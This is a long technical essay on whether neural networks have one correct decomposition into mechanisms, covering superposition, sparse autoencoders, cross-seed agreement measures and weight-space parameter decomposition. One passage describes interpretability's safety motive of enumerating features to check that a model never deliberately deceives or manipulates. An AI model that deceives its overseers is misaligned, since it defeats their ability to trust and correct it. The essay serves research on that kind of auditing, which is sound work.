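# Do neural networks have one correct decomposition into mechanisms, or many?

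## What a decomposition is, and what a single correct answer would mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. A network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can read an algorithm directly from them. Researchers therefore split the network into simpler parts and study those. A description of the network in terms of these parts is called a decomposition, and each part is called a component. A component may be a direction in the space of a layer's activations (the list of numbers the layer produces for a given input), a piece of the weights, or a small subnetwork.

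Several methods produce decompositions automatically. When researchers run one of them twice on the same network and change only the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, they usually get partly different components. If the network has only one correct decomposition, at least one of the two results contains errors, but if it has many equally faithful decompositions, both results may be right.

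### Neurons, features and superposition

The single neuron is the obvious candidate for a part. This choice works well in the early layers of some image classifiers, where researchers have found neurons that respond to curves and little else. It seldom works in language models, because many of their neurons are polysemantic, which means that each one activates on several unrelated things and no single label fits it.

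*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes an explanation for why one neuron takes part in many features, meaning properties of the input such as "this text is in Arabic". If a network represents features as directions in activation space, 100 dimensions have room for only 100 features at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. By allowing a little interference between features, the network can store more of them than it has neurons, so the features share neurons. This is called superposition.

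Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, showed the effect in very small networks that squeeze a list of feature values $x$ into fewer numbers $h$ and then try to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. When the network had two dimensions for five features that were active most of the time, it stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning zero on most inputs, it stored more than two.

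Superposition is useful only when features are sparse enough that they rarely combine to produce a false signal. Suppose five feature directions of length 1 are spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane. If one feature is active at strength 1, the reading along either neighbouring direction is cos 72°, or 0.31. A bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU removes that false signal. But if two features 144 degrees apart are both active at strength 1, the reading along the direction between them is 0.62, and 0.31 remains after the bias, so an absent feature appears to be present.

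If real networks work this way, the parts worth finding are directions, and nothing in the architecture marks them. But Elhage and colleagues studied toy networks with features they had planted, and they said it was very unclear what would carry over to real ones.

### Sparse autoencoders and their relatives

The most common tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. For an activation vector $x$ with $d$ numbers, it computes

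$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation, the encoder, produces a list $z$ of $m$ non-negative numbers, called latents. Usually $m$ is many times larger than $d$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the latents to zero. The second equation, the decoder, adds up one vector $d_i$ for each active latent, weighted by that latent's value $z_i$, so that $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$. The decoder vectors together form the dictionary. A latent's feature is the property that researchers take it to represent. For example, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time, for the 768-number activations of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

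Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\right]$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second, the sum of the latents' strengths, penalises using too many latents or using them too strongly. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. A TopK SAE doesn't need this penalty, because its $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ largest entries and zeroes the rest.

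Neither term in the loss measures what the network does with $x$ afterwards, or whether $d_i$ means anything. It is an extra assumption that a dictionary with a low loss will correspond to the network's own features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) calls this assumption a fundamental premise of the method.

Three other kinds of decomposition are common. A transcoder is a sparse model trained to approximate a layer's input-output map rather than reconstruct its activations. Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into a sum of parts, only a few of which are needed for any one input. A circuit is a subgraph of a network's components and connections that reproduces a chosen behaviour.

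### The hope of a canonical set

Safety was Elhage and colleagues' main practical reason to care about superposition. They wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate, and they thought the ability to "identify and enumerate over all features" would be a large step towards that. Someone with a full list could check every feature, including dangerous ones that nobody had thought to look for. They expected the check to show, for instance, that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. They did not expect it to show that a model has no deception features at all, since any model that represents the world will represent deception too.

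Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the common goal as a canonical set of features, meaning a set that is unique, complete and atomic, so that no feature splits into smaller ones. Completeness matters for safety because an incomplete set could leave out something dangerous. Uniqueness matters because a check that passes on one set might fail on another that describes the network equally well. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that the hope of listing all features seems to presuppose a unique, objective decomposition.

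They credit the point to Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. In 2024, Smith gave several reasons to doubt the "strong feature hypothesis", Smith's name for the claim that directions with simple, readable meanings account for a network's whole computation. Smith accepted the weaker claim that networks represent many interesting things as directions.

One of Smith's objections concerns uniqueness. Take a network that represents coloured shapes by combining three colour directions with three shape directions. An SAE with a large enough dictionary could instead learn nine vectors, one for each combination, such as "red circle". This dictionary is larger than one with six vectors, but it needs only one active latent per object instead of two, and the reconstruction alone doesn't make it obvious which is right. Smith's other objections concern readability and completeness.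 A variable that counts the passes through a loop has a clear role in a computation but corresponds to nothing in the input or output. A chess program that chooses a move because a 200-move search favoured it may have no direction that represents the reasons for that choice.

These arguments concern what is possible, and they don't establish how often real networks behave like the examples. The opposite view has recent defenders. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) proved in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that if a precise version of the linear picture holds, there is only one economical dictionary. They grant that one might take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the picture itself.

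### Three questions that are easy to confuse

When researchers say that neural networks have "many solutions", they may mean any of three things.

They may mean that many weight settings compute the same function, which is certainly true. Elhage and colleagues give the example of applying an invertible matrix $M$ to a network's word embeddings (the vectors that represent words) and $M^{-1}$ to the weights that read them. This changes the embeddings without changing the network's outputs.

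They may mean that many different networks solve the same task. Two training runs of a language model can reach the same accuracy and still differ in what they compute on unusual inputs, or in how they compute it. Research that compares features across models addresses this claim. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Lan and colleagues that the spaces spanned by SAE features are similar even across different language models.

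Or they may mean that one network, with its weights fixed, has many decompositions. Researchers study this by running the decomposition method repeatedly on that network. The hope of finding a canonical set depends on this question.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A function might have countless equivalent weight settings, each with exactly one good decomposition, and these decompositions might translate into each other. In the embedding example, a feature direction $a$ becomes $Ma$. Or every training run might produce the same network, and that network might still have many good dictionaries.

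### Agreement between runs and recovery of the truth

Two decompositions count as the same if they differ only in the order or scale of their components. The latents of an SAE have no inherent order, so shuffling them together with their encoder and decoder vectors gives the same function and the same features. With ReLU, doubling a latent's encoder weights and bias and halving its decoder vector also leaves every output unchanged. Most training recipes prevent this rescaling by fixing every decoder vector at length 1.

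A decomposition is identifiable if the data and the stated criteria allow only one solution. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) distinguishes two senses of the word. A sparse autoencoder is statistically identifiable if independent runs, given unlimited data, return nearly the same dictionary and activate nearly the same latents on each input. It is structurally identifiable if it recovers the true concepts that generated the data. Researchers can measure statistical identifiability on any network, but they can measure structural identifiability only where they know the true concepts, which in practice means on artificial data.

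Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a decomposition is correct. A method that always returned the network's own neurons would give the same answer on every run, but the neurons would be as polysemantic as before. SAEs can fail in a similar way. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that in toy experiments, SAEs learned the true features exactly when they used the true average number of active latents, which was 11. When they used 5, they blended features that tended to occur together, and every latent was affected. Since the blending follows correlations in data that all runs share, separate runs could settle on the same wrong vectors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If their strengths also keep a fixed ratio, one merged vector reconstructs the data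 just as well with fewer active latents, so training for sparsity favors it in every run.

Correct results don't guarantee agreement between runs either, because each run can find a different part of the truth. Suppose a layer has 2,000 true features and a dictionary has room for 1,000. One run could return the first thousand and another the second thousand, so every component would be correct but the two runs would have none in common. Nelson and colleagues call agreement between runs a prerequisite for recovering the truth. That holds if recovery means finding the whole set every time, but not if finding part of it counts.

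Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different latents, so agreeing on the dictionary does not always determine a single decomposition. For example, suppose a dictionary in the plane has vectors of length 1 at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, and two latents are active at a time. An activation of length 1 at 45 degrees is 0.71 of the 0-degree vector plus 0.71 of the 90-degree vector. It is also 0.52 of the 30-degree vector plus 0.52 of the 60-degree vector. A TopK SAE's loss is the same for both, while a penalty on total strength would be lower for the second.

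Disagreement between SAEs can have more than one cause. Ghosh and colleagues work out conditions under which an SAE trained on part of the data should learn the same features as one trained on all of it. Two of these conditions are that all the best solutions share one set of vectors and that training comes close to a best solution. If the first fails, the criteria allow several answers. If only the second fails, there may be a single best answer that training doesn't reach. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement they found to the many local optima of the SAE loss, points that no small change of the weights improves. This doesn't establish how much worse those local optima are than the best solution. If they are practically as good, the distinction between the two failures matters much less.

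### How researchers measure agreement

To compare two runs, researchers usually compare their decoder vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The simplest summary is the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). For each vector of run A one finds the nearest vector of run B, and then one averages the similarities:

$$\mathrm{MMCS}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,\cos(a_i, b_j)$$

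Several vectors of A may share one partner in B. One-to-one matching prevents this by pairing each vector of A with a different vector of B to maximize total similarity, usually with the Hungarian algorithm.

An example with two vectors per run shows the difference. If run A has vectors at 0 and 10 degrees and run B has vectors at 5 and 90 degrees, both of A's vectors are 5 degrees from B's first vector. The MMCS from A to B is therefore cos 5°, or 0.996, which looks like almost perfect agreement. From B to A, the 5-degree vector again scores 0.996, but the 90-degree vector is 80 degrees from its nearest match and scores 0.174, so the MMCS is about 0.585. One-to-one matching has to include the 90-degree vector too, and the best pairing, 0 with 5 and 10 with 90, also gives about 0.585. The MMCS from A to B doesn't show that both of A's vectors are close to the same vector in B and neither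 is close to the other.

The choice of matching rule has mattered less in real dictionaries than the example suggests. Paulo and Belrose prefer one-to-one matching on principle but found little difference in practice, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two rules picked out nearly identical sets of matched features. Some papers report several measures. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) gives the MMCS averaged over both directions, the share of vectors whose best match exceeds 0.7, and a stricter share that requires the encoder and decoder vectors to have the same best match, both with a similarity above 0.7. The shares are useful because an average of 0.585 could come from one perfect match and one failure, as above, or from two mediocre matches.

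A score also needs a baseline, because chance alone produces an MMCS above zero. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine that averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.036. The MMCS, however, uses the highest of many cosines for each vector. Among 32,768 random vectors, the nearest one to a given vector has a cosine with it of roughly 0.15, about four standard deviations above the average. The closest pair in the whole collection has a cosine of about 0.21, according to a limit law in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013).

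Chance scores rise quickly as the dimension falls. *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* describes SAEs trained on a layer of 128 dimensions, where the best-match scores formed one peak near 1 and another near 0.3. The lower peak looked almost exactly like the scores of random vectors, so a score of 0.3 there doesn't indicate even weak agreement.

Unrelated trained latents can score higher than random vectors, though. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* describes a GPT-2 latent that activates on "make sure" and has no counterpart in a dictionary of 768 latents. Its nearest neighbour there, which activates on words like "suggest" and "note", still scores 0.35, about three times what the best of 768 random vectors would reach. Trained vectors are probably concentrated in the directions most common in the activations, so even unrelated ones are somewhat similar.

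The starting weights can raise the score too. Korznikov and colleagues forced decoder vectors to stay close to their random initial values and lost little on standard tests. They suspect that ordinary SAEs also move less from their starting point than expected. Two runs that begin from the same weights could then agree because of those weights, not because of the network. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, had started from the same seed, and they warn that good matches reported between its layers probably depend on this. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tracked the share of vectors with a match above 0.9 as pairs of runs trained. The share fell to 0.300 for runs that had the same initial weights but different data order, and rose to 0.198 after 200 million activations for runs with different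 seeds.

That rise means a low score may partly reflect a short training run. Ghosh and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For one type of SAE on Google's Gemma-2-2B model, 2% of features had a strict match in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference's after 5 million tokens.

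## Two decompositions of one language model's weights

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed one small language model several times and got noticeably different parts. They suggest that the results may differ because one network has a space of faithful decompositions. The paper's core contributors work at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company.

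### How the method splits a weight matrix

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) splits a network's weights rather than its activations. An SAE or a transcoder describes a layer using a function with a different form from the layer's own, so it is hard to trace the description back to the weights that do the computing. VPD avoids this problem because its parts are made of weights.

A weight matrix $W$ turns a list of activations $x$ into the product $Wx$. VPD writes each matrix as a sum:

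$$W = \sum_{c} U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each term $U_cV_c^{\top}$ is a subcomponent, a rank-one matrix built from two vectors. Given an input $x$, it multiplies $U_c$ by the dot product $V_c \cdot x$. So $V_c$ determines which inputs the subcomponent responds to, and $U_c$ determines what it adds to the output. The last term, $\Delta$, is the part of the weights that the subcomponents don't account for.

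A weight matrix has infinitely many sums of this kind, so the method needs criteria for choosing between them. Bushnaq and colleagues use four.

The parts must be parameter-faithful, meaning they add up to the original weights. Including $\Delta$ guarantees this, and a penalty keeps $\Delta$ small so that the subcomponents account for nearly all of the weights.

The subcomponents must be minimal, meaning that the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input. A second network, trained alongside the subcomponents, estimates how much each one matters at each token. This estimate, the causal importance $g$, ranges from 0 for a subcomponent that can be removed without affecting the output to 1 for one that must stay. A penalty on $g$ pushes the estimates down.

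They must be mechanistically faithful. In VPD this means that every set of subcomponents that includes the important ones should give the original output. To test this, the method ablates subcomponents, which means weakening or removing them. It multiplies each one by

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

A subcomponent with $g = 1$ keeps its full strength whatever $r$ is, while one with $g = 0$ can have any strength from none to full. Training penalises differences between the ablated network's predictions and the original's. Some values of $r$ are random, and others are chosen adversarially, by an optimiser that searches for the values that make these differences largest.

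Finally, the parts must be simple. A rank-one matrix is already simple, but it can hold two unrelated mechanisms that the network uses on different inputs. So a further penalty is larger for one subcomponent that matters on half the inputs than for two that each matter on a quarter of them.

Bushnaq and colleagues use an imaginary lookup table to explain why it must be possible to ablate the unimportant parts in any combination. For every training example, one could invent a separate set of weights that gives the right output on that example, and mark it as important there and nowhere else. Removing all the unimportant parts together would always leave the right output, even though the parts would have nothing to do with how the network computes it. The table fails the stricter test of removing any combination, because if only some of the unimportant parts were removed, the rest would spoil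 the output.

### Agreement between seeds

The target network is a four-layer transformer, the usual architecture for language models, with 67 million parameters. VPD split 24 of its weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still in use at the end of training. On average, about 205 matter at any one token. Many have an interpretable role. For example, one responds to the word "it" and another to conjunctions such as "and", "or" and "but".

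Bushnaq and colleagues then ran the decomposition with five seeds and did the same for two kinds of transcoder. A per-layer transcoder imitates one layer, while the latents of a cross-layer transcoder can also contribute to later layers. They trained each kind both locally, which penalises errors in the output of each imitated layer, and end-to-end, which penalises changes in the network's final predictions, as VPD does.

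| Parts compared | MMCS between seeds |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, local training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, local training | 0.61 |
| VPD, V vectors | 0.52 |
| VPD, U vectors | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoder, end-to-end training | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, end-to-end training | 0.35 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD before training, V vectors | 0.13 |
| VPD before training, U vectors | 0.13 |
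| VPD before training, whole subcomponents | 0.01 |

The 0.28 for whole subcomponents looks much worse than the scores for the separate vectors, but it is roughly what those scores imply. To compare two matrices by cosine similarity, one treats each as a long list of numbers. For rank-one matrices the dot product of these lists factorises:

$$\sum_{i,j} (U_iV_j)(U'_iV'_j) = (U\cdot U')(V\cdot V')$$

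The lengths factorise in the same way, so the cosine of two subcomponents is the cosine of their U vectors times the cosine of their V vectors. Multiplying 0.48 by 0.52 gives 0.25.

The measured score needn't equal this product exactly, because an average of products differs from a product of averages. Suppose half the subcomponents match at 0.9 in both vectors and the other half at 0.1 in both. Each vector's average is 0.5, so the product of the averages is 0.25, but the average of the products is 0.41. The score can also be lowered if the nearest U vector and the nearest V vector belong to different subcomponents, because then no single subcomponent matches well in both.

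The scores are well above those before training, so the runs find related subcomponents. But with an average score of 0.28, at most 28% of the subcomponents can have an exact counterpart in another run, and reaching 28% would require all the others to score zero. Reversing both vectors leaves a subcomponent unchanged, so comparing only the U vectors could miss a match. The score for whole subcomponents doesn't depend on these signs, so they don't explain the disagreement.

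### The argument from many solutions

Bushnaq and colleagues say they are uncertain how much emphasis to put on these scores. Their reasoning, with its unstated step filled in, runs as follows:

1. Neural networks learn well partly because they are highly degenerate. Many different solutions are good, so training can easily find one.
2. VPD's constraints may also leave many optimal sets of parts, all of them mechanistically faithful.
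3. If so, runs with different seeds will usually find different sets.
4. Disagreement between runs is therefore compatible with every run being right, and faithfulness is a better aim than agreement.

They call this "quite possible" and think the same may hold for dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs. They still consider agreement desirable, other things being equal.

The conclusion depends on the second step. The first step supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because it is about degeneracy of the target network, while the second is about degeneracy of the decomposition's objective once the weights are fixed.

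The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues have the first kind but not the second. With a two-dimensional hidden layer, rotating the hidden plane by any angle replaces $W$ with $RW$. This leaves the function unchanged, because it depends only on $W^{\top}W$ and the bias, and $W^{\top}R^{\top}RW = W^{\top}W$. Infinitely many weight settings therefore compute the same function. But each has an obvious decomposition into one part for each column of $W$, since the network uses a column only when the corresponding input feature is present.

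Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, tested whether SPD, a predecessor of VPD that uses only random ablations, would find these columns. They tried it on one network with five features in two dimensions and another with 40 features in ten. In both, the mean max cosine similarity between the true columns and the recovered parts was 1.000, and the result held across different seeds. So the first kind of degeneracy doesn't prevent a method from finding the same correct answer every time.

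The two kinds are still related. When a subcomponent is unimportant on some input, the weights can change along its direction without affecting the output on that input, so Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey describe their method as an approximate way to measure degeneracy on different parts of the data. But a network can have many such directions on each input and still have only one best way of dividing them up.

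### Splitting an identity matrix

A two-by-two identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, shows how one fixed matrix can have many equally good decompositions. Here are two of them:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

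Each part in the first pair passes on the input's component along one of the two axes. The second pair does the same for axes turned by 45 degrees. For any two perpendicular vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$ of length 1, $b_1b_1^{\top} + b_2b_2^{\top}$ is the identity. Bases that aren't perpendicular also work if each part uses different vectors for input and output, so there are even more choices.

Whether one pair is better depends on the inputs. Suppose every input lies along one of the original axes. For the input $(1, 0)$, the first pair needs only one part, because the other outputs zero. The turned pair needs both, because its parts output $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, -0.5)$, which must be added to get the correct output, $(1, 0)$. A penalty on the number of important parts therefore selects the first pair.

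Now suppose the inputs are spread evenly around a circle. Almost every input has a component along both vectors of any pair, so both parts are almost always important. Rotating the pair changes none of the penalties, because the inputs have the same distribution in every direction. Adversarial ablation doesn't distinguish between the pairs either, because when both parts have importance 1, the formula for $m$ keeps both at full strength, and only their sum affects the output.

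Here the second step of the argument is true, and comparing runs part by part would be misleading. If two runs each split a 768 × 768 identity matrix perfectly, but in unrelated random bases, their best matches would average only about 0.12, roughly the same as for random vectors.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey created this situation in a toy network by inserting an identity matrix between the two halves of the superposition model. SPD again found the planted columns. It split the two-by-two identity matrix into two subcomponents that summed to the matrix and were almost always needed together.

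Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey found a larger case in a network that uses 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions. SPD split the matrix that reads out the neurons' results into 50 subcomponents, which in the paper's words "need not align with any particular basis". An older method had split the same matrix into about 100 parts, one per function. The researchers at first thought either answer was possible. They came to regard the 50 subcomponents as one large mechanism, partly because SPD's decomposition reproduced the role of individual neurons more closely. This reason for preferring one decomposition doesn't depend on agreement between runs.

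In such cases the individual subcomponents are arbitrary, but their sum is not. If two runs differ only in this way, the subcomponents that don't match individually should still span the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues found this kind of pattern in SAEs.

In a related comparison for VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues grouped subcomponents that tend to be important together into larger components and compared those between seeds. The score rose only from 0.28 to 0.32. It should have risen much more if the disagreement came mainly from arbitrary splitting within large mechanisms and the grouping had found those mechanisms. But it's doubtful that the grouping found them. Bushnaq and colleagues hadn't tuned it carefully, and it counts only subcomponents that matter at the same token, so it can miss mechanisms that work across several tokens.

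### Training on the output alone

The table shows another possible source of disagreement, the training objective. When Bushnaq and colleagues switched from local to end-to-end training, the score of the per-layer transcoders fell from 0.81 to 0.44 and that of the cross-layer transcoders from 0.61 to 0.35. VPD scored slightly higher than either kind of end-to-end transcoder. Much of the gap between VPD and ordinary transcoders may therefore come from their different objectives rather than from VPD's decomposition of weights.

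SAEs show a similar effect. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compares three training objectives for SAEs inserted into the small version of GPT-2. One group of SAEs learned to reconstruct the activations at their own layer. A second learned only to preserve the model's final predictions. A third learned to preserve the predictions and keep the activations in all later layers close to their original values.

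The SAEs in the second group needed fewer active latents. At one layer where all three types damaged the predictions by similar amounts, the local SAE used about 69 latents per token, the output-only SAE used 28, and the SAE with the extra constraint used 37. But the output-only SAEs learned quite different features from one seed to the next, while the other two types learned similar features across seeds. Braun and colleagues concluded that many different sets of features can produce the same output distribution.

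That resembles the second step of the degeneracy argument, except that the many solutions weren't clearly faithful to the network. After an output-only SAE, the activations in later layers were far from the original ones, so the model may have reached its predictions through different computations. When the later activations also had to match, agreement returned, but the SAEs used about nine more latents per token.

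The agreement among local SAEs may partly reflect their shared training data. Braun and colleagues think these SAEs use much of their capacity to represent structure in the dataset that matters little to the network's predictions.

VPD has protection against detours that output-only SAEs lack, because its parts add up to the network's own weights and have to work under many different ablations. Bushnaq and colleagues tested how much this helps by inserting each decomposition into the model in different ways. They trained per-layer transcoders end to end, giving every layer its original input, and the best of these raised the model's prediction loss by only 0.18. When errors from earlier layers could reach later ones, transcoders trained this way raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5. VPD raised it by between 0.32 and 0.42 in every arrangement. VPD runs are therefore less likely to disagree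 merely because each has learned its own way of compensating for errors.

They also trained a version of VPD with an added penalty for changing the network's internal activations. The penalty reduced the error in those activations only from 0.41 to 0.33, so ordinary VPD already preserves them nearly as well. They normally leave the penalty out because a perfect match would also reproduce interference from superposition that has no effect on the output. They don't report whether the penalty makes decompositions from different seeds more similar, which would be the natural counterpart to Braun and colleagues' experiment.

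### Whether the runs are equally faithful

The second step can explain the seed scores only if the runs are different and equally faithful. Bushnaq and colleagues don't show this. They list detailed losses for their main run but not for the five runs in the seed comparison, which used the same settings.

The main run also falls well short of its own ideal, because ablating some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents changes the output drastically. The change is measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same. When the optimiser had 20 steps to find damaging ablations of these subcomponents, the divergence was 0.83. With 80 steps it was 3.8, and with 320 steps it was 40.2.

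The runs may instead differ because none of them has reached a best solution. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much greater robustness is achievable, and a better optimiser might make the runs' results agree. The earlier toy experiments give this explanation some support. In networks that spread one computation over two or three layers, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey found that SPD's results depended on the seed. They suspected unlucky starting weights, and didn't take the variation as a sign that those networks had several correct decompositions.

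However, requiring complete robustness would rule out good decompositions. A network with superposition has many inactive mechanisms that each add a little interference, which normally roughly cancels out. An unrestricted optimiser could remove only the mechanisms whose interference has one sign, so that the remaining interference adds up and changes the output. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. Without one, it is hard to say when two decompositions are equally faithful.

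A different experiment provides some indirect evidence. It compared four decompositions trained with between half and four times the main run's number of available subcomponents. All four reached about the same sparsity and reconstruction, yet their subcomponents had low cosine similarity across decompositions. This supports the idea that different decompositions can score about equally well on the objective, though it doesn't show that any of the four was close to the best possible score.

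That experiment tested for feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. VPD should resist this because if it split one mechanism into many specialised copies and marked only one as important, ablation would leave some of the others switched on, and they would distort the output. As expected, the number of subcomponents active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, however many were available. In transcoders, the number of active features grew roughly in step with dictionary size.

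Bushnaq and colleagues also measured what share of the parts in a smaller decomposition had more than one match, with a cosine above 0.5, in a decomposition eight times larger. The share was 57.0% for per-layer transcoders and 2.7% for VPD. This comparison is biased toward VPD, because its parts seldom match well between runs, so few could have more than one match. The steady number of parts in use is better evidence. It suggests that VPD avoids one source of non-uniqueness, the dependence on dictionary size, but it doesn't show which 7,000 or so parts a run will find.

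### Narrower targets and redundant mechanisms

Agreement can be much higher when the task is smaller. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes only the weights that the same four-layer model uses on two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with the usual "np" and "pd". Two runs with different seeds agreed strongly, especially in their V vectors.

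The main exceptions were U vectors in the query and key matrices, which together determine how much attention one token pays to another. Their outputs affect attention only through dot products, so both sets of vectors can rotate together without changing the result. Adversarial ablation should prevent this, since a partly ablated key matrix still has to work with the original query matrix. But Vigouroux and Sharkey consistently find weaker agreement here, and take it as a sign that some rotation remains.

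Their result could mean that runs converge when optimisation is easier. In one toy network, the targeted method took about 500 training steps, compared with about 2,500 for a full decomposition. But a narrow target also allows fewer solutions. When Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted a single feature in the toy network with the hidden identity matrix, the method found one part, which mapped that feature's direction to itself. It had to recover the whole matrix only when they targeted several features. The strong agreement on two prompts therefore doesn't show that the full model has a unique decomposition.

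The targeted run also gave a much coarser description, with 77 subcomponents, while the same prompts activate 1,708 in the full decomposition. The targeted method can merge two subcomponents in one matrix if they always act together in a fixed proportion on the target inputs. So what counts as one part depends partly on which inputs one wants to explain.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, describe a related risk. When they used SPD to explain GPT-2's behaviour on only two sentences, most of the network was irrelevant to the task. Training could use the irrelevant subcomponents to build a smaller circuit that gives the right answers but isn't the one GPT-2 uses. To discourage this, they added losses computed with only some of the layers replaced at a time.

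In a toy transformer that has to find an earlier marker and copy the token after it, SPD recovered the two-step circuit that Christensen and Smith expected. It used one subcomponent in each of five matrices and eleven in the sixth, which carries the identity of the copied token. Christensen and Smith say the ground truth is hard to establish even in this toy model, and their evidence for faithfulness comes largely from ablations.

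Such evidence is limited when mechanisms are redundant. Suppose a network has two mechanisms, A and B, and either is enough to produce the right answer. A decomposition can mark A as important and B as unimportant. Ablating B by any amount then leaves the answer unchanged, so the decomposition passes the test for mechanistic faithfulness. Another decomposition can pass with the roles reversed. The penalty on importance favours marking only one as important, and if the penalty is the same for both, which one is marked may depend on the random seed.

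Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small network with two attention layers to copy a number, to check whether their method misses redundant mechanisms. During training they switched each layer off at random 40% of the time, always leaving at least one on, so the network learned the task twice. The decomposition missed many of the redundant subcomponents. They detected this by comparing the effect of removing a subcomponent from the full network with the effect of removing it from the recovered circuit alone. If the removal did much more harm in the circuit, the full network must have contained a backup that the circuit lacked.

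The same test gave preliminary signs of missing backups in their decomposition of the four-layer model's ability to process CSS, the language for styling web pages. It gave no such signs for the numpy and pandas prompts in a 12-layer model. But the test works for only a small fraction of subcomponents, and Vigouroux and Sharkey consider the question far from settled for both full and targeted decompositions.

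If redundancy is common, some runs may disagree because each found a real mechanism and missed its backup. This matters when someone wants to remove a piece of knowledge from a model. If they delete mechanism A because it is the source in one decomposition, the model can still give the answer through its backup, B.

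## Many weight settings that compute the same function

The argument about VPD starts from the premise that neural networks are highly degenerate, so training has many good solutions to find. Different weight settings that give exactly the same outputs are easy to construct, but it is harder to establish how much further freedom trained networks have and how often that freedom involves different mechanisms.

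### Free directions in an attention head

An attention head is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's activations by a value matrix $W_V$, which compresses them into a short list of numbers, often 128. It takes a weighted average of these lists and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$, which expands it to full size again. Nothing nonlinear happens between the two multiplications, so only the product $W_OW_V$ affects the output. For any invertible 128 × 128 matrix $C$,

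$$(W_O C^{-1})(C W_V) = W_O W_V$$

All $128^2 = 16{,}384$ entries of $C$ can vary independently, so each head has 16,384 directions in which its weights can move without changing any output. If the model's activations have 4,096 numbers, the two matrices contain about a million weights, and the number of free directions is 1.6% of that.

A different $C$ would change the 128 intermediate numbers without changing the network's behavior, which matters to anyone who tries to interpret those numbers one at a time.

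### Degeneracy that depends on training

Every transformer has this freedom, and researchers can work around it by studying the product. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue that trained networks have additional degeneracy from three sources, which depend on what the network has learned.

Different weights can compute the same function when activations are linearly dependent. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation $f$. A neuron in the next layer with weights 3 and 1 on them receives $4f$ from them, and so does one with weights 2 and 2. This holds for every neuron in the next layer, so if that layer has 512 neurons, a single dependence gives 512 independent directions in which the weights can change without changing the function.

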